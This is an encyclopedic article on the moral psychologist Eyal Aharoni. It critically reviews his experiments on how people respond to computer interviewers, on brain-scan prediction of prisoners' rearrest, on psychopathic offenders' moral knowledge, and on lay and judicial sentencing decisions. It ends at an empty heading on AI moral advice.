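# Eyal Aharoni: career and research on moral judgment, punishment and AI

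## Education, appointments and an early experiment on computers

Eyal Aharoni is a moral psychologist at Georgia State University in Atlanta, where he belongs to the psychology department, the philosophy department and the Neuroscience Institute. He is best known for two studies roughly a decade apart. In the first, he and his colleagues used prisoners' brain scans to predict who would be rearrested after release. In the second, *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked people to compare moral evaluations written by humans with those written by GPT-4, a large language model (LLM). He has also run experiments on how people decide how to punish offenders.

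Moral psychology is the empirical study of how people make and justify judgments of right and wrong. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, places the evaluative judgments people form when someone breaks a moral norm at the centre of the field. Moral psychologists study what people condemn, how strongly and on what grounds, and leave the question of whether they are right to ethics. Neurolaw is research on what neuroscience can contribute to law, for example to sentencing or predicting reoffending. It includes neuroprediction, which the review *Neuroprediction and A.I. in Forensic Psychiatry and Criminal Justice* defines broadly as the use of brain measures to forecast behaviour, prognosis or treatment outcomes. In Aharoni's research, the term refers more narrowly to forecasting rearrest from brain activity.

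### Training and appointments

Aharoni earned bachelor's degrees in psychology and religious studies from the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2000. According to the curriculum vitae on his old University of New Mexico page, he was already working at Santa Barbara's Research Center for Virtual Environments and Behavior by then, first as an assistant and technician and from 2001 to 2002 as research staff. The job gave him practice in running experiments on how people respond to artificial figures and led to his first listed publication, a 2004 conference paper with Jeremy Bailenson and others. The paper compared two ways of measuring whether people perceive a virtual figure as a social presence: watching how they behave around it and asking them.

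He stayed at Santa Barbara for graduate work, earning a master's degree in 2005 and a doctorate in developmental and evolutionary psychology in 2009. His supervisor was Alan Fridlund, a psychologist who holds that smiles and frowns are mainly messages to other people and only loosely reflect what someone feels. With Fridlund, Aharoni learned to treat social behaviour as having a function and to be wary of people's explanations of their own behaviour. His dissertation, *Why do we punish? Studies of lay judgments against criminal offenders*, applied this approach to criminal justice. Much of it was about retribution, which means punishing offenders because they deserve it, not to prevent future crime.

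In 2007, while still a doctoral student, Aharoni became a research fellow of the MacArthur Foundation's Law and Neuroscience Project, directed by the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga. There he trained in law and neuroscience. In 2008 he completed a certification course at the Mind Research Network in Albuquerque in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The same year he published a paper with Gazzaniga, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Chadd Funk on whether neurological evidence can help courts assess criminal responsibility. Gazzaniga and Sinnott-Armstrong later co-authored the rearrest study with him.

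From 2009 Aharoni held a postdoctoral fellowship at the Mind Research Network and in the psychology department of the University of New Mexico, and a federal research training award supported him from 2010 to 2012. His most frequent co-author in these years was Kent Kiehl, who studies psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness, shallow emotion and impulsive, antisocial conduct. A University of New Mexico profile from the period describes research on aggression and moral reasoning in psychopathy, on ordinary people's motives for punishing, and on what such findings might mean for violent crime and jury decisions. He had mostly studied the people who judge offenders when he was in Santa Barbara, and in New Mexico he also learned to study offenders themselves, using brain scanners and clinical interviews.

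After the fellowship he became a research associate at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation based in Santa Monica. His work there is less clear than his work elsewhere. His author profile at The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, lists experience running surveys, experiments and longitudinal follow-up studies. RAND commonly does all three, but the profile does not link this experience to his job there.

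Aharoni most likely moved to Georgia State between 2015 and 2017. *Multimodal imaging measures predict rearrest* (Steele, Claus and colleagues, 2015), a follow-up to the prison study with Aharoni as third author, still lists him at RAND in August 2015. *Justice at All Costs?* (Watzek, Bond and colleagues, 2017), a poster on sentencing for a psychology convention in Boston in May 2017, lists all its authors, including Aharoni, at Georgia State. He may have moved before August 2015, since journals often print the institution where an author did the work rather than the one the author has since joined.

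Aharoni's profile at The Conversation still lists him as an assistant professor, which is out of date. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) at the Technical University of Munich introduced him as an associate professor of neuroscience, philosophy and psychology when he spoke for it in June 2025 (*Pandora's Bots?*, 2025).

By then AI had become a main subject of his research. He told The Jerusalem Post that this grew out of his work on moral decisions in the legal system, because lawyers had begun to consult chatbots about their cases and he wondered what ChatGPT and similar systems could contribute. His work on AI also goes back to an older interest, on which he had run one experiment of his own as a graduate student. His curriculum vitae of about 2012 has two headings under research interests, "Justice Psychology" and "Agency Detection". The second covers the ways people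 recognise a mind in something else, and under it he listed human-computer interaction and anthropomorphism.

### The human-or-computer interviewer

In *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) studied how much a mere label changes the way people treat a machine. Aharoni had presented results at a conference in 2004. In earlier studies, many of them by the communication researcher Clifford Nass, people had applied ordinary manners to computers. For instance, they rated a computer tutor more kindly when they did so in its presence. Many of these studies had no human comparison group, so they couldn't show whether people were as polite to the computer as they would be to a person. In the studies that did have one, people usually responded more weakly to the computer.

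Aharoni and Fridlund added unequal power. In many real conversations, one person judges and the other hopes for a good verdict. The researchers thought praise or rejection might provoke a social response even to a machine. They admitted that this was speculative, as there was little earlier work to go on.

Forty psychology students, twenty men and twenty women, took part in what they believed was a study of internet job interviews. Each filled in an online questionnaire, then sat alone at a screen and answered ten spoken questions on topics such as adjusting to the first year of college, with 45 seconds for each answer. The experimenter told half the students that the interviewer was a live person in another lab, and the other half that it was an artificially intelligent computer program. Either way, the interviewer would supposedly analyse their answers and decide whether they deserved the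 job.

Every student heard the same recording of a man's voice instead of a live interviewer. The researchers had flattened its intonation and distorted it with a filter so that it could pass for either a person or a machine, and had tested the effect on 23 listeners beforehand. The experimenter attributed the strange sound to a simulated slow internet connection in the "human" condition and to speech software in the "computer" condition. After the last question, each student learned whether they had got the job, a result the researchers had fixed in advance. The two labels and two outcomes made four groups of ten students.

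A hidden camera filmed the sessions; the experimenter disclosed it afterwards and asked for consent to keep the tape. Two judges, blind to the condition, watched each recording and marked for every question whether the student had smiled, frowned, fidgeted and so on. They also marked silence-fillers, remarks a student added after seeming to have finished. The score for each behaviour runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means it occurred during all ten questions.

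Students smiled more when they had heard that the interviewer was human (mean .132) than when they had heard it was a computer (.084). They also filled the silences in more of the questions, 47.2% against 28.0%. Both differences were statistically significant. They were about 0.7 and 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment that changed only what students had heard about the voice interviewing them.

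On the questionnaires, however, students did not rate the "human" as nicer, more likeable, more sociable or more expert than the "computer", and they did not report different emotions after talking to it. Those who got the job felt more curious and excited, and found the interviewer more likeable and competent, whether it was labelled a human or a computer, even though all the students knew the interview was a mock one.

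Aharoni and Fridlund explained the split with Fridlund's view that a smile is a message rather than an overflow of happiness. On this view, people can smile more at one interviewer without feeling any happier, much as they smile while talking on the telephone. On this account, the students were managing the impression they made by deferring to and engaging someone whose opinion of them had consequences, and the computer lacked the standing to call for that effort. The silence-fillers fit the same explanation, because a human interviewer creates an obligation to keep the conversation going that a program apparently does not.

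The behavioural finding deserves some trust because the recording was identical in both conditions, but it rests on twenty students per label and two of fifteen measures. The judges coded seven main behaviours. The researchers dropped four because the scores were too unevenly distributed for the statistical tests, and a fifth, embarrassment, because the two judges hardly agreed on when they saw it. Neither reason depends on whether the label made a difference. The researchers' decision to set aside eight exploratory behaviours for "insufficient power" is more troubling. If they calculated power from the differences they had observed, as researchers often do, then low power just means that the result was not significant, and the label may simply have had no clear effect on those eight measures.

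The experiment found no difference in the students' stated impressions of the two interviewers, but this does not establish that they thought equally well of both. Aharoni and Fridlund put the statistical power of these comparisons below .3, so the experiment would have missed a real difference of the size in question more than two times out of three. Some ratings hint that rejection lowered students' opinion of the computer more than their opinion of the human. The computer's expertise rating was 1.3 points lower on a seven-point scale when it rejected students than when it accepted them, while the human's was only 0.4 points lower. Students rejected by the computer also rated it as less intelligent and less objective, though neither difference was statistically significant. Aharoni and Fridlund concluded that students were "more affected by a rejection from the human", but their analysis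 of the emotion ratings found no such interaction, and the hints in the impression ratings point the other way.

At the end, the researchers asked the students whether they had believed the story, and scored belief from 0 to 1. The mean was .90 in the computer condition and .35 in the human condition. Those means, and the spread around them, match what yes-or-no answers would give if 18 of 20 students believed the voice was a computer and 7 of 20 believed it was human. Aharoni and Fridlund did not think this undermined their findings. They argued that the difference in smiling would not have appeared if the doubters had really discounted the label, so people seem to have treated the voice as human during the conversation, whatever they suspected.

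That is possible, but suspicion could also have produced some of the effect. A student who hears a robotic voice just after the experimenter has said it is a live person might well smile because the situation is funny. The silence-fillers also have another explanation. People who think software is analysing their speech may stop cleanly at the end of an answer because they expect a program to handle afterthoughts poorly, which would be a practical adjustment unrelated to the listener's social status. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations from the paper's own. A larger sample of students who believed what they had been told would have helped with the first, and a measure of what they thought the program could understand would have helped with the second.

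Aharoni and Fridlund ended by conjecturing that something labeled "computer" needs a much richer voice and appearance to get the same treatment as something labeled "human", even when the latter sounds unnatural. They had no machine that could test this properly. When Aharoni returned to the subject with GPT-4, he had people rate the answers before telling them that a computer had written some of them.

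## Studies of prisoners: brain activity, rearrest and moral judgment

Courts and parole boards predict behaviour when they decide on bail, sentences and early release. Clinicians predict reoffending poorly when they rely on their own opinion, and tools based on age, criminal record, drug use and other risk factors do better. Impulsivity is one of the strongest of these factors, and assessors infer it from interviews, personality tests and case files. In *Neuroprediction of future rearrest*, Aharoni, Vincent and colleagues (2013) asked whether a brain scan could improve such predictions by measuring self-control more directly.

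### The rearrest study

The participants were 96 men aged 20 to 52 in two New Mexico state prisons. Before his release, each man did a go/no-go task in a mobile scanner. Letters appeared for a quarter of a second each, and he had to press a button as fast as he could for an X and not press it for a K. Because 84% of the letters were Xs, pressing became a habit, and the men wrongly pressed for about a quarter of the Ks.

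The researchers studied the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), a region that is active when people make errors or must hold back a response. For each man, they compared ACC activity on wrong presses with activity on correct ones. They had chosen the exact spot to measure beforehand, using scans of 102 healthy adults in Connecticut who were not offenders. This was a sensible precaution, because searching the whole brain for the spot that best fits an outcome is likely to produce a match by chance.

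The men left prison between 2007 and 2010, and in the summer of 2011 a background-check company searched national, state and county records for new arrests. The follow-up averaged just under three years and lasted at most about four. About 53% of the men had a new felony arrest, not counting minor parole and probation violations.

A simple count of arrests would have been misleading because a man released in 2010 had less time to get arrested than one released in 2007. The researchers instead used survival analysis, which medical statisticians apply to deaths after a diagnosis. At each point after release, it compares the men arrested at that point with those not yet arrested. A man with no arrest by the end of the study counts for as long as the researchers observed him, without any assumption about what he did afterwards.

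For each one-unit increase in the ACC measure, the rate of rearrest was about half as high (ratio 0.51, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.76). This estimate is adjusted for the men's age at release, alcohol and drug problems, error rate on the task, and scores on the two halves of a standard psychopathy checklist, Factor 1 (callousness and glibness) and Factor 2 (impulsive and antisocial behaviour). The paper's abstract describes the result as roughly doubled odds of rearrest for men with low ACC activity. Activity in a control region elsewhere in the frontal lobe had no clear link with rearrest.

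The link was weaker, with a ratio of 0.72, when the researchers left the other risk factors out of the model. The doubling therefore depends partly on which risk factors they chose to hold constant, which calls for some caution in a sample of 96.

### From doubled odds to one man

The researchers split the 96 men into equal halves by ACC activity. In the low-activity half, 60% (29 of 48) were rearrested, compared with 46% (22 of 48) in the high-activity half. If a parole board had used the scans to predict that every man in the low half would be rearrested and every man in the high half would not, it would have been correct for 29 men in the low half and 26 in the high half, or 55 of 96. If it had predicted rearrest for everyone, without scans, it would have been correct for 51.

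Doubled odds also sound like a bigger increase in risk than they are. A 46% chance of rearrest means odds of 46 to 54, or about 0.85. Doubling those odds gives 1.7, which is a chance of 63%. If a man's age and record put his risk at 10%, doubling his odds raises it to about 18%, so he will still most likely not be rearrested.

The pseudonymous science blogger Neurocritic (2013), in *Are Cognitive Factors Related to Criminal Reoffending?*, made a similar point about parole. A rule based on the scan would wrongly flag the 40% of low-activity men who were not rearrested and miss the 46% of high-activity men who were. Aharoni and his co-authors themselves wrote that their results, even if replicated, did not address whether such predictions are suitable for individuals. They said that before anyone used brain measures that way, the measures would have to prove accurate enough in large random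 samples and meet the legal standard of proof, and their use would have to respect offenders' rights.

They also doubted that a brain marker could ever beat existing risk tools on its own, though it might improve them. They thought a marker, if courts did admit one, would be most suitable where the standard of proof is low, such as in deciding who gets treatment, and least suitable in sentencing. One advantage they saw was that brain activity, unlike a risk factor such as age at first offence, can change, so a treatment might target it.

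### Prediction on new data

A more serious objection concerned the word "predict". The researchers had checked their result by bootstrapping: they drew 9,999 new samples at random from the same men and repeated the analysis on each. This tests whether a result depends on a few unusual cases, but not whether the model would work on men whose data weren't used to build it. A model nearly always fits the data it was built on better than new data.

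Because the researchers had published each man's data with the paper, outsiders could test this. The neuroscientist Poldrack (2013), in *How well can we predict future criminal acts from fMRI data?*, first reproduced the reported link between the ACC and rearrest with the help of the statistician Jeanette Mumford. They then divided the men into ten groups, fitted the model to nine and predicted the outcomes of the tenth. They did this for each group in turn and repeated the whole procedure 100 times. They scored the predictions with a measure that is 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.25 for always forecasting a 50% chance of rearrest. A model without brain data that gave every man the same forecast scored 0.214. Adding ACC activity lowered the score to 0.207, and adding age as well lowered it to 0.203. Poldrack concluded that the scan carried information about rearrest but that the gain was "exceedingly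 small".

Aharoni's group examined the accuracy of their predictions in Aharoni, Mallett and colleagues (2014), *Predictive accuracy in the neuroprediction of rearrest*. Their main measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen man who was rearrested than to a randomly chosen man who was not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%. The model's AUC was over 75% with ACC activity and 68% without it. These figures measure how well the model ranks pairs of men. They do not mean that three-quarters of the men the model flags will be rearrested. When asked about the new paper in the comments under his post, Poldrack replied that it did not fully address the problem, because it still did not test prediction outside the sample.

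The meaning of low ACC activity is also disputed. The 2013 paper treats it as a sign of weak impulse control. Neurocritic suggested that the men with low activity might simply have cared less about making mistakes, and pointed out that wrong presses in the published data were slightly slower than correct ones (358 against 346 milliseconds), whereas hasty errors should be faster. But in a 2015 follow-up on 45 of the same men, Steele and colleagues reported averages in the scanner of 599 milliseconds for correct presses and 359 for errors, which fits the impulse-control explanation well. The two figures for correct presses are too far apart to describe the same task performance, so one of them is probably wrong or measures something else. Until this is resolved, reaction times can't settle the dispute.

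### Did the result hold up?

The 2015 study added electrical recordings from the scalp, which track brain activity over milliseconds, whereas fMRI takes seconds. About 50 milliseconds after a mistake, a negative wave appears. A positive wave follows, peaking between 200 and 400 milliseconds after the mistake, and researchers associate it with consciously weighing the error. The 24 men who were rearrested had larger positive waves than the 21 who were not, but the negative waves did not differ between the groups.

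In this smaller group, ACC activity alone was no longer a statistically significant predictor of rearrest (p = .16). A simple model using only that measure classified 25 of the 45 men correctly, one more than predicting rearrest for everyone would have. The study's main reported accuracy, 83.33%, came from a machine-learning method that combined the ACC measure with the electrical ones and predicted each man's outcome from a model trained on the others. This was the kind of test Poldrack had asked for, although a very small one. No whole number of men out of 45 gives 83.33%, but 20 of the 24 rearrested men does, so the figure probably describes only that group. If so, it leaves out how often the method wrongly predicted rearrest for the other 21.

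The most demanding test came from Aharoni's own laboratory, in *The Neuroprediction of Recidivism*, a 2021 dissertation by Corey Allen, his doctoral student at Georgia State. Allen used scans of 442 prisoners, most of them women, to locate the ACC region again, then measured activity there in 95 of the original men. ACC activity still predicted their non-violent rearrests, and including it raised the AUC at twelve months from .676 to .715. A measure of how closely the ACC and the insula worked together at rest also helped with prediction in 91 of these men. These results suggest that the original finding did not depend on the exact placement of the region, but because they come from the original men, they do not show whether the finding holds for other prisoners.

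Allen studied 538 further offenders from the same New Mexico project, 290 male and 248 female, with an average follow-up of about five years. Among the men, ACC activity did not predict rearrest within four years for felonies overall, non-violent felonies or violent felonies. Age at release and psychopathy scores did predict the men's felony rearrests, so the records were good enough to reveal predictors. Over the full follow-up, men with low ACC activity were 1.27 times as likely to be rearrested for a violent felony, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .08).

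Among the women, ACC activity did predict non-violent rearrest, but in the opposite direction. Women with higher activity were more likely to be rearrested. Allen points to earlier studies in which the link between error-related brain activity and impulsivity differed by sex, so the reversal may be real, but the evidence for it is weak. The four-year result (p = .046) comes from a one-tailed test, which is meant for effects in a direction the researcher has predicted. A two-tailed test would give about .09. The result over the full follow-up was stronger (p = .018) and would remain significant in a two-tailed test.

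Allen calls this "modest support" for the model and a partial validation, which seems generous. The 2013 finding was about men, most of their new arrests were for non-violent crimes, and the larger sample showed no effect for that outcome, as Allen acknowledges. Differences between the studies could have weakened a real effect. For instance, the new sample included offenders as young as 15, and the search for arrests covered only state and county records. But the prison system, the scanner and the task were the same, so the result should have been fairly easy to replicate. Allen also cites a 2021 study of 127 men by Zijlmans and colleagues, in which ACC activity during errors did not predict rearrest when tested on its own. On this evidence, ACC activity has not held up as a general marker of risk.

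Aharoni was also a co-author of *Age of gray matters*, in which Kiehl, Anderson and colleagues used machine learning to predict recidivism from signs of ageing in the brain. They started from the fact that age is one of the best predictors of antisocial behaviour. Even a brain measure that predicted well in new samples would predict arrests, which depend on where police look as well as on what people do. It also would not show whether low ACC activity leads to rearrest, because anything that both lowers ACC activity and gets people into trouble would produce the same pattern. Only an experiment that changed the activity and then followed the men could show that.

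### Whether psychopathic offenders know right from wrong

Someone who has trouble controlling their impulses may still know that an act is wrong. Aharoni also studied whether imprisoned offenders with psychopathic traits have that knowledge, publishing on the question with Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl in 2012 and 2014. This matters legally because in many courts an insanity defence depends on whether the defendant could know that the act was wrong.

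The standard test relies on the difference between moral and conventional transgressions. A moral transgression, such as hitting someone, is wrong whatever the authorities say, usually because it harms somebody. A conventional one, such as talking in class, only breaks a social custom and becomes acceptable if the teacher permits it. According to *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2014), children as young as three can reliably tell the two apart.

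Earlier work by the psychologist James Blair had suggested that psychopaths could not distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. The offenders in his small sample tended to say that no transgression was acceptable, whoever allowed it. This was the opposite of the mistake one might expect, which is to treat hitting as a mere breach of etiquette. The usual explanation is that psychopaths lack empathy, so they do not see a victim's suffering as a special kind of reason, and all rules look alike to them. Another possible explanation is that the prisoners condemned everything because they wanted to look reformed.

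*Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs* (2012) was an attempt to rule that out. Aharoni and his two co-authors gave the task to 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy and to a comparison group outside prison. Participants had to choose between the two categories rather than judge each act freely, which made it harder to condemn every act. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts, but IQ and some individual components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong. Aharoni later reused the scenarios in his research on GPT-4.

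Levy objects that the forced choice made the task easier, so offenders with a real deficit might have passed. He also points out that offenders who scored higher on the emotional traits of psychopathy, which include a lack of empathy, did worse at the task. Blair's explanation would predict a deficit in these offenders, and a total score that mixes emotional coldness with impulsiveness and a criminal past could easily hide it. The 2012 study is good evidence against the claim that psychopaths as a group can't draw the distinction, but much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that emotional coldness makes it harder to draw.

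A sorting task also has a limit that no change of format would remove, because a man can give the correct answer without caring about it. Some researchers think that people high in psychopathy know society's standards as well as anyone but do not share them. The 2024 review *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that tried to separate knowing standards from sharing them. It asked some American online workers whether they themselves found the action in a moral dilemma acceptable, and others whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathic traits affect both a person's own standards and their understanding of society's. However, the participants were not prisoners, and few probably had the extreme scores common in Kiehl's samples.

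## Experiments on how people decide to punish

Before he began scanning prisoners, Aharoni was studying how people decide what to do with someone a court has found guilty. Since his dissertation, he has asked what people are trying to achieve when they punish.

Retribution, or punishment as desert, calls for a sentence in proportion to how serious and wicked the crime was, according to *Comparing sentencing judgments of judges and laypeople* (2022). Deterrence uses the threat of punishment to discourage future crimes, and incapacitation protects the public by keeping the offender away from it. Philosophers call both of these aims consequentialist because they justify punishment by its results. *Exploring Free Will Beliefs and Attitudes Towards Punishment* (2026) points out that retribution also limits punishment, since it rules out any sentence out of proportion to the wrong, whereas the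 wish to prevent harm can justify locking someone up for a very long time.

Most people endorse several of these aims when asked, so researchers try to infer people's motives from the sentences they choose. They describe a crime, change one feature that matters for one aim but not another for a randomly chosen half of the participants, and compare the average sentences. According to *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment*, the harm done and the offender's intention matter for retribution, while publicity and the chance of detection matter for the consequentialist aims. For example, a theft that is hard to detect may need a heavier penalty to deter others, but it is no more wicked than one that is easy to detect, so people who punish it more are probably thinking about deterrence.

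### Punishment with no practical benefit

In *Punishment without reason* (2012), Aharoni and Fridlund asked whether people would still punish an offender if doing so brought no practical benefit, which would leave something like desert as the motive. They found that people would, and like several other researchers they proposed a dual-process explanation. *Moral foundations, intuitions of justice, and the intricacies of punitive sentiment* describes such an account, in which seeing a moral violation triggers an intuitive wish to punish, and deliberate reasoning then justifies the intuition or, less often, overrides it.

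Removing every benefit of punishment from a story is hard, because participants may still believe that punishment deters even if the story rules this out. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, avoided this problem by letting people pay to punish someone who would never find out about the punishment. Hidden punishment cannot teach the offender a lesson, yet both victims and onlookers often chose it.

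Some real sentences also seem to serve no practical purpose. A court in Texas gave the El Paso gunman 90 consecutive life sentences, though he can serve only one. In *Punishment after Life*, Aharoni, Nahmias and colleagues (2024) asked whether ordinary people value the years a prisoner will not live to serve. In their first experiment, 130 students sentenced a 50-year-old man who had tried to murder two children. Half chose a term of 10 to 50 years, which he might survive, and the rest chose a term of 60 to 100 years, which would make him at least 110 before release. The students then read four reasons for leniency, such as remorse or a brain injury, and could revise the sentence after each one.

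The students sentencing a man who would be dead still chose terms well above the minimum, and they shortened them by an average of 5.9 years, close to the other group's 6.8. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that people apply a retributive rule of thumb even where it has no effect. The chosen terms are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because students who thought the number meaningless and clicked at random on the 40-year scale would average 20 years above the minimum, and by the paper's figures the posthumous sentences began about 22 years above it. Random clicking explains the reductions less well. However, all the students read the reasons in the same order and saw their previous answer each time, and being asked four times whether to change a sentence may itself suggest that one should.

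When the students explained their sentences, roughly half mentioned what the offender deserved or a duty to punish, and only about one in eight mentioned protecting the public, deterrence or rehabilitation. Some students with the posthumous scale said the number made no difference. On average, students with that scale also said that a single 50-year sentence would not satisfy them, while students with the shorter scale said it would. Students may therefore have wanted the extra years partly because they were available.

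In the second experiment, a representative sample of 182 American adults voted on a ballot measure that would let judges impose consecutive life sentences. Participants read that the offenders would never get parole either way. Even so, 73% voted for the measure, and a stated cost of $10 million to taxpayers made no detectable difference. But these voters didn't necessarily want judges to impose such sentences. Some may have trusted judges to decide, or seen a second life sentence as insurance in case an appeal court overturned the first.

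### Evidence of a brain disorder

If people punish mainly according to what offenders deserve, evidence that makes an offender less blameworthy should shorten the sentence. But legal scholars have warned that brain evidence could also lengthen it, because an offender who cannot control himself may seem less guilty but more dangerous. In *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments* (2019), Allen, Vold and colleagues, including Aharoni, suspected that earlier studies had missed these opposing effects because they asked only about prison. Participants who wanted to assign less blame but more supervision had to express both in one number.

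They gave 330 American adults, recruited online, the case of a man guilty of sexually assaulting a neighbour. Participants chose a prison term of up to four years, read an expert report and could then revise the term. They could also add up to four years of involuntary hospital treatment after prison. The report said that the man was healthy, that psychologists had diagnosed an impulse control disorder, or that neurologists had found a large tumour in the part of his brain that controls impulses. These are the average terms in years, with the total added here:

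| Expert report | Prison | Hospital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2.49 | 0.46 | 2.95 |
| Psychological disorder | 1.65 | 1.64 | 3.29 |
| Brain tumour | 0.95 | 1.99 | 2.94 |

Participants gave the man with the tumour much less prison time than the healthy man, but almost exactly the same total time in custody. The total depended more on whether treatment had worked. They gave him about 2.1 years if surgeons had removed the tumour and 3.8 years if they could not operate.

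The warning about danger was wrong in this experiment. Participants thought the man with an inoperable tumour was about as dangerous as the man whose therapy had failed, and the man with a removed tumour less dangerous than the man whose therapy had succeeded. They found the tumour patient less responsible and less deserving of punishment, which accounted statistically for his shorter prison term but not for his longer hospital stay. Allen and colleagues suggest that people may have felt a duty to care for him, but they did not measure this. The difference in hospital time between the tumour and the psychological disorder was also small (p = .045), and they later treat it as absent when explaining why they could not run their planned analysis of motives.

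A tumour is also an unusual kind of brain evidence because it is a foreign growth that a surgeon can remove, so people may attribute the crime to the tumour rather than the man. Participants did think the crime reflected his character less when he had a tumour. A scan showing low activity in an otherwise normal brain, like those in the rearrest study, might excuse him far less. Other experiments have given mixed results. Several found that brain evidence made no difference to sentences, and in a 2014 study that Aharoni co-authored, participants recommended the death penalty more often when the prosecution presented brain images.

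### The cost of imprisonment

Aharoni's group has repeatedly tested whether the cost of prison affects the sentences people choose, which it should not if punishment depends strictly on what the offender deserves. In the first experiment, which Watzek and colleagues presented in 2017, people chose shorter sentences when they learned what prison cost, and even shorter ones as the cost rose. The group published this line of work in *Behavioral Sciences & the Law* as "Justice at any cost?", according to ScienceBlog's *People likely to temper criminal sentences when given information about the cost*. About a fifth of the participants would accept virtually any cost, according to Science Trends' *Transparency About The Costs Of Incarceration Mitigates Sentencing Attitudes*.

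People may choose shorter sentences after a reminder of what prison costs because they normally forget a cost they care about, or because the reminder makes them give it too much weight. *Slippery scales* (Aharoni, Kleider-Offutt and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which the group tried to separate these explanations by telling some participants that a third party would pay for the prison place. Participants who read nothing about cost chose much the same sentences as those who believed prison was free to taxpayers. This suggests that people forget the cost, though participants could also take a reminder as a sign that the researchers hope for leniency.

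The 2020 paper concerned a 17-year-old convicted of selling methamphetamine. In the first experiment, with 234 American adults, some participants read that each year of detention would cost taxpayers $148,000. They chose an average of 1.96 years, about 29% less than the 2.75 years chosen by those who did not read this. Telling people that each year would prevent three violent crimes had no clear effect, but the researchers had taken that number from a pilot survey of what people already believed, so it may not have been new to participants. The cost statement also said that the money could otherwise pay for support known to reduce reoffending. Some participants may therefore have chosen less detention because they thought support would prevent crime better, rather than mainly to save taxpayers money.

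In the second experiment, 301 people received no figures. Those who had to list three negative consequences of locking the boy up chose 1.74 years, about 20% less than people who listed positive consequences or unrelated words. Aharoni and colleagues take this as evidence that people need only a reminder, not new information. But only about a quarter of the listed consequences concerned money or other uses for it, and half concerned harm to the boy. This weakens the case against retribution, because someone who realises that detention is harsher than they had thought may decide that he deserves fewer years.

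*Nudges for Judges* (Aharoni, Kleider-Offutt and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a reminder of prison's drawbacks would change the sentences given by judges, who know more about prison than lay people and might not need one. The 87 Minnesota state judges in the study read the case of a man who had swung a crowbar at a woman and taken her wallet. Half also read that prison would burden taxpayers and the man's family, make him less employable and raise his odds of committing further serious crimes. These judges imposed 61.6 months on average, and the others 65.2 (p = .045). The difference is 5.6%, or under four months. The paper reports a 15.87% change because it divides the difference by the 23-month range in the state's sentencing guidelines. At the paper's average of $33,000 a year to keep a prisoner, the shorter sentence would save about $10,000.

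That is far less than the drop of 20 to 30% among lay people, but it doesn't show that judges care less about costs. The judges had a narrow guideline range, while the lay participants could go down to zero. The judges also read no dollar amount. In a 2013 experiment by other researchers, judges who saw the true cost of prison in a rape case gave sentences about 30% shorter. In an earlier study by Aharoni's group, prosecutors recommended almost a third more prison time when they saw no costs.

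The groups differed more clearly in their stated beliefs. The Minnesota judges mostly agreed that judges should consider the negative consequences of a sentence, whether or not they had just read a list of them. Lay people and prosecutors in the group's other studies did not support considering costs, although costs affected the sentences they chose. The comparison is still imperfect because "negative consequences" includes more crime, which nearly everyone thinks a judge should consider, while "costs" suggests money.

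### Intuition and desert

Aharoni interprets these experiments as showing that people punish largely by intuition and consider little beyond the information they are given. The cost studies support the second claim well, since even judges changed their sentences after reading information they already knew. They also show that people can revise their first judgment. *Is It All About Retribution?* (2020) develops a similar idea, that people may pursue practical aims only when something draws their attention to the long-term consequences.

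The evidence that people invent their reasons afterwards is weaker. In *Punishment after Life*, students by design explained their sentences after choosing them, so they may already have had their reasons in mind. The reasons people gave also matched their sentencing. Students most often cited desert as their reason for imposing useless years, and participants who read about the tumour correctly said that it had reduced the sentence they chose. Lay people and prosecutors who denied that costs should count and then let them count overlooked an influence on their judgment, which is different from making up a reason.

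A retributivist would also object to the phrase "punishment without reason", because it assumes that only future benefits count as reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* describes a hypothetical offender who will never commit another serious crime and lives at ease on a tropical island, while faked films of him in prison clothes deter everyone else. Many people feel that there is still some reason to punish him. If they are right, "he deserves it" is a complete answer, even from someone who can give no other reason. In *Retribution*, Murphy bases desert on human dignity and denies that it is vengeance under another name. A judgment also isn't wrong just because it was made quickly.

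This seems a good reply to the 2012 experiments. Experiments of this kind cannot refute it, because they show what motivates people to punish, not whether it should. The reply works less well for posthumous sentences, since a dead man cannot undergo what he deserves. A retributivist could say that the extra years express condemnation, but hardly any of the students gave that reason. The intuition is also less common than some retributivists suppose. In *Does suffering suffice?*, a survey of about 900 people on a rape case, participants did not widely endorse the view that an offender's deserved suffering is enough to justify punishing him.

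### From written cases to courts

The cases in these experiments were a paragraph or two long and left little doubt about guilt. Participants heard no lawyers or victims and saw no defendant. The typical Minnesota judge finished the survey in four minutes. Most of the experiments also offered only prison as a punishment, and Mott and Solomon found in *Alternative punishments* that lay people impose significantly less of it when they can use other sanctions too. The number of years people chose is therefore weak evidence of what they would want in a real case. The differences between groups are more reliable, because everyone in an experiment faced the same artificial choice.

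Lay people rarely set prison terms, so their answers are more informative about voters, who elect legislators and, in many states, judges. The Minnesota study comes closest to a real court because it used working judges and real guidelines, but it covers only one crime in one state. In a hearing, judges would consider much more information alongside a line about costs, so its effect might be smaller. Critics also fear that judges would differ in how much weight they give costs and so treat similar offenders unequally. Aharoni and colleagues found no sign of this, although 87 judges are too few to rule it out. Colorado and Missouri have already adopted policies of telling judges what sentences cost, so researchers could look for both effects by comparing sentences from before and after the change.

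## How people judge and rely on AI moral advice

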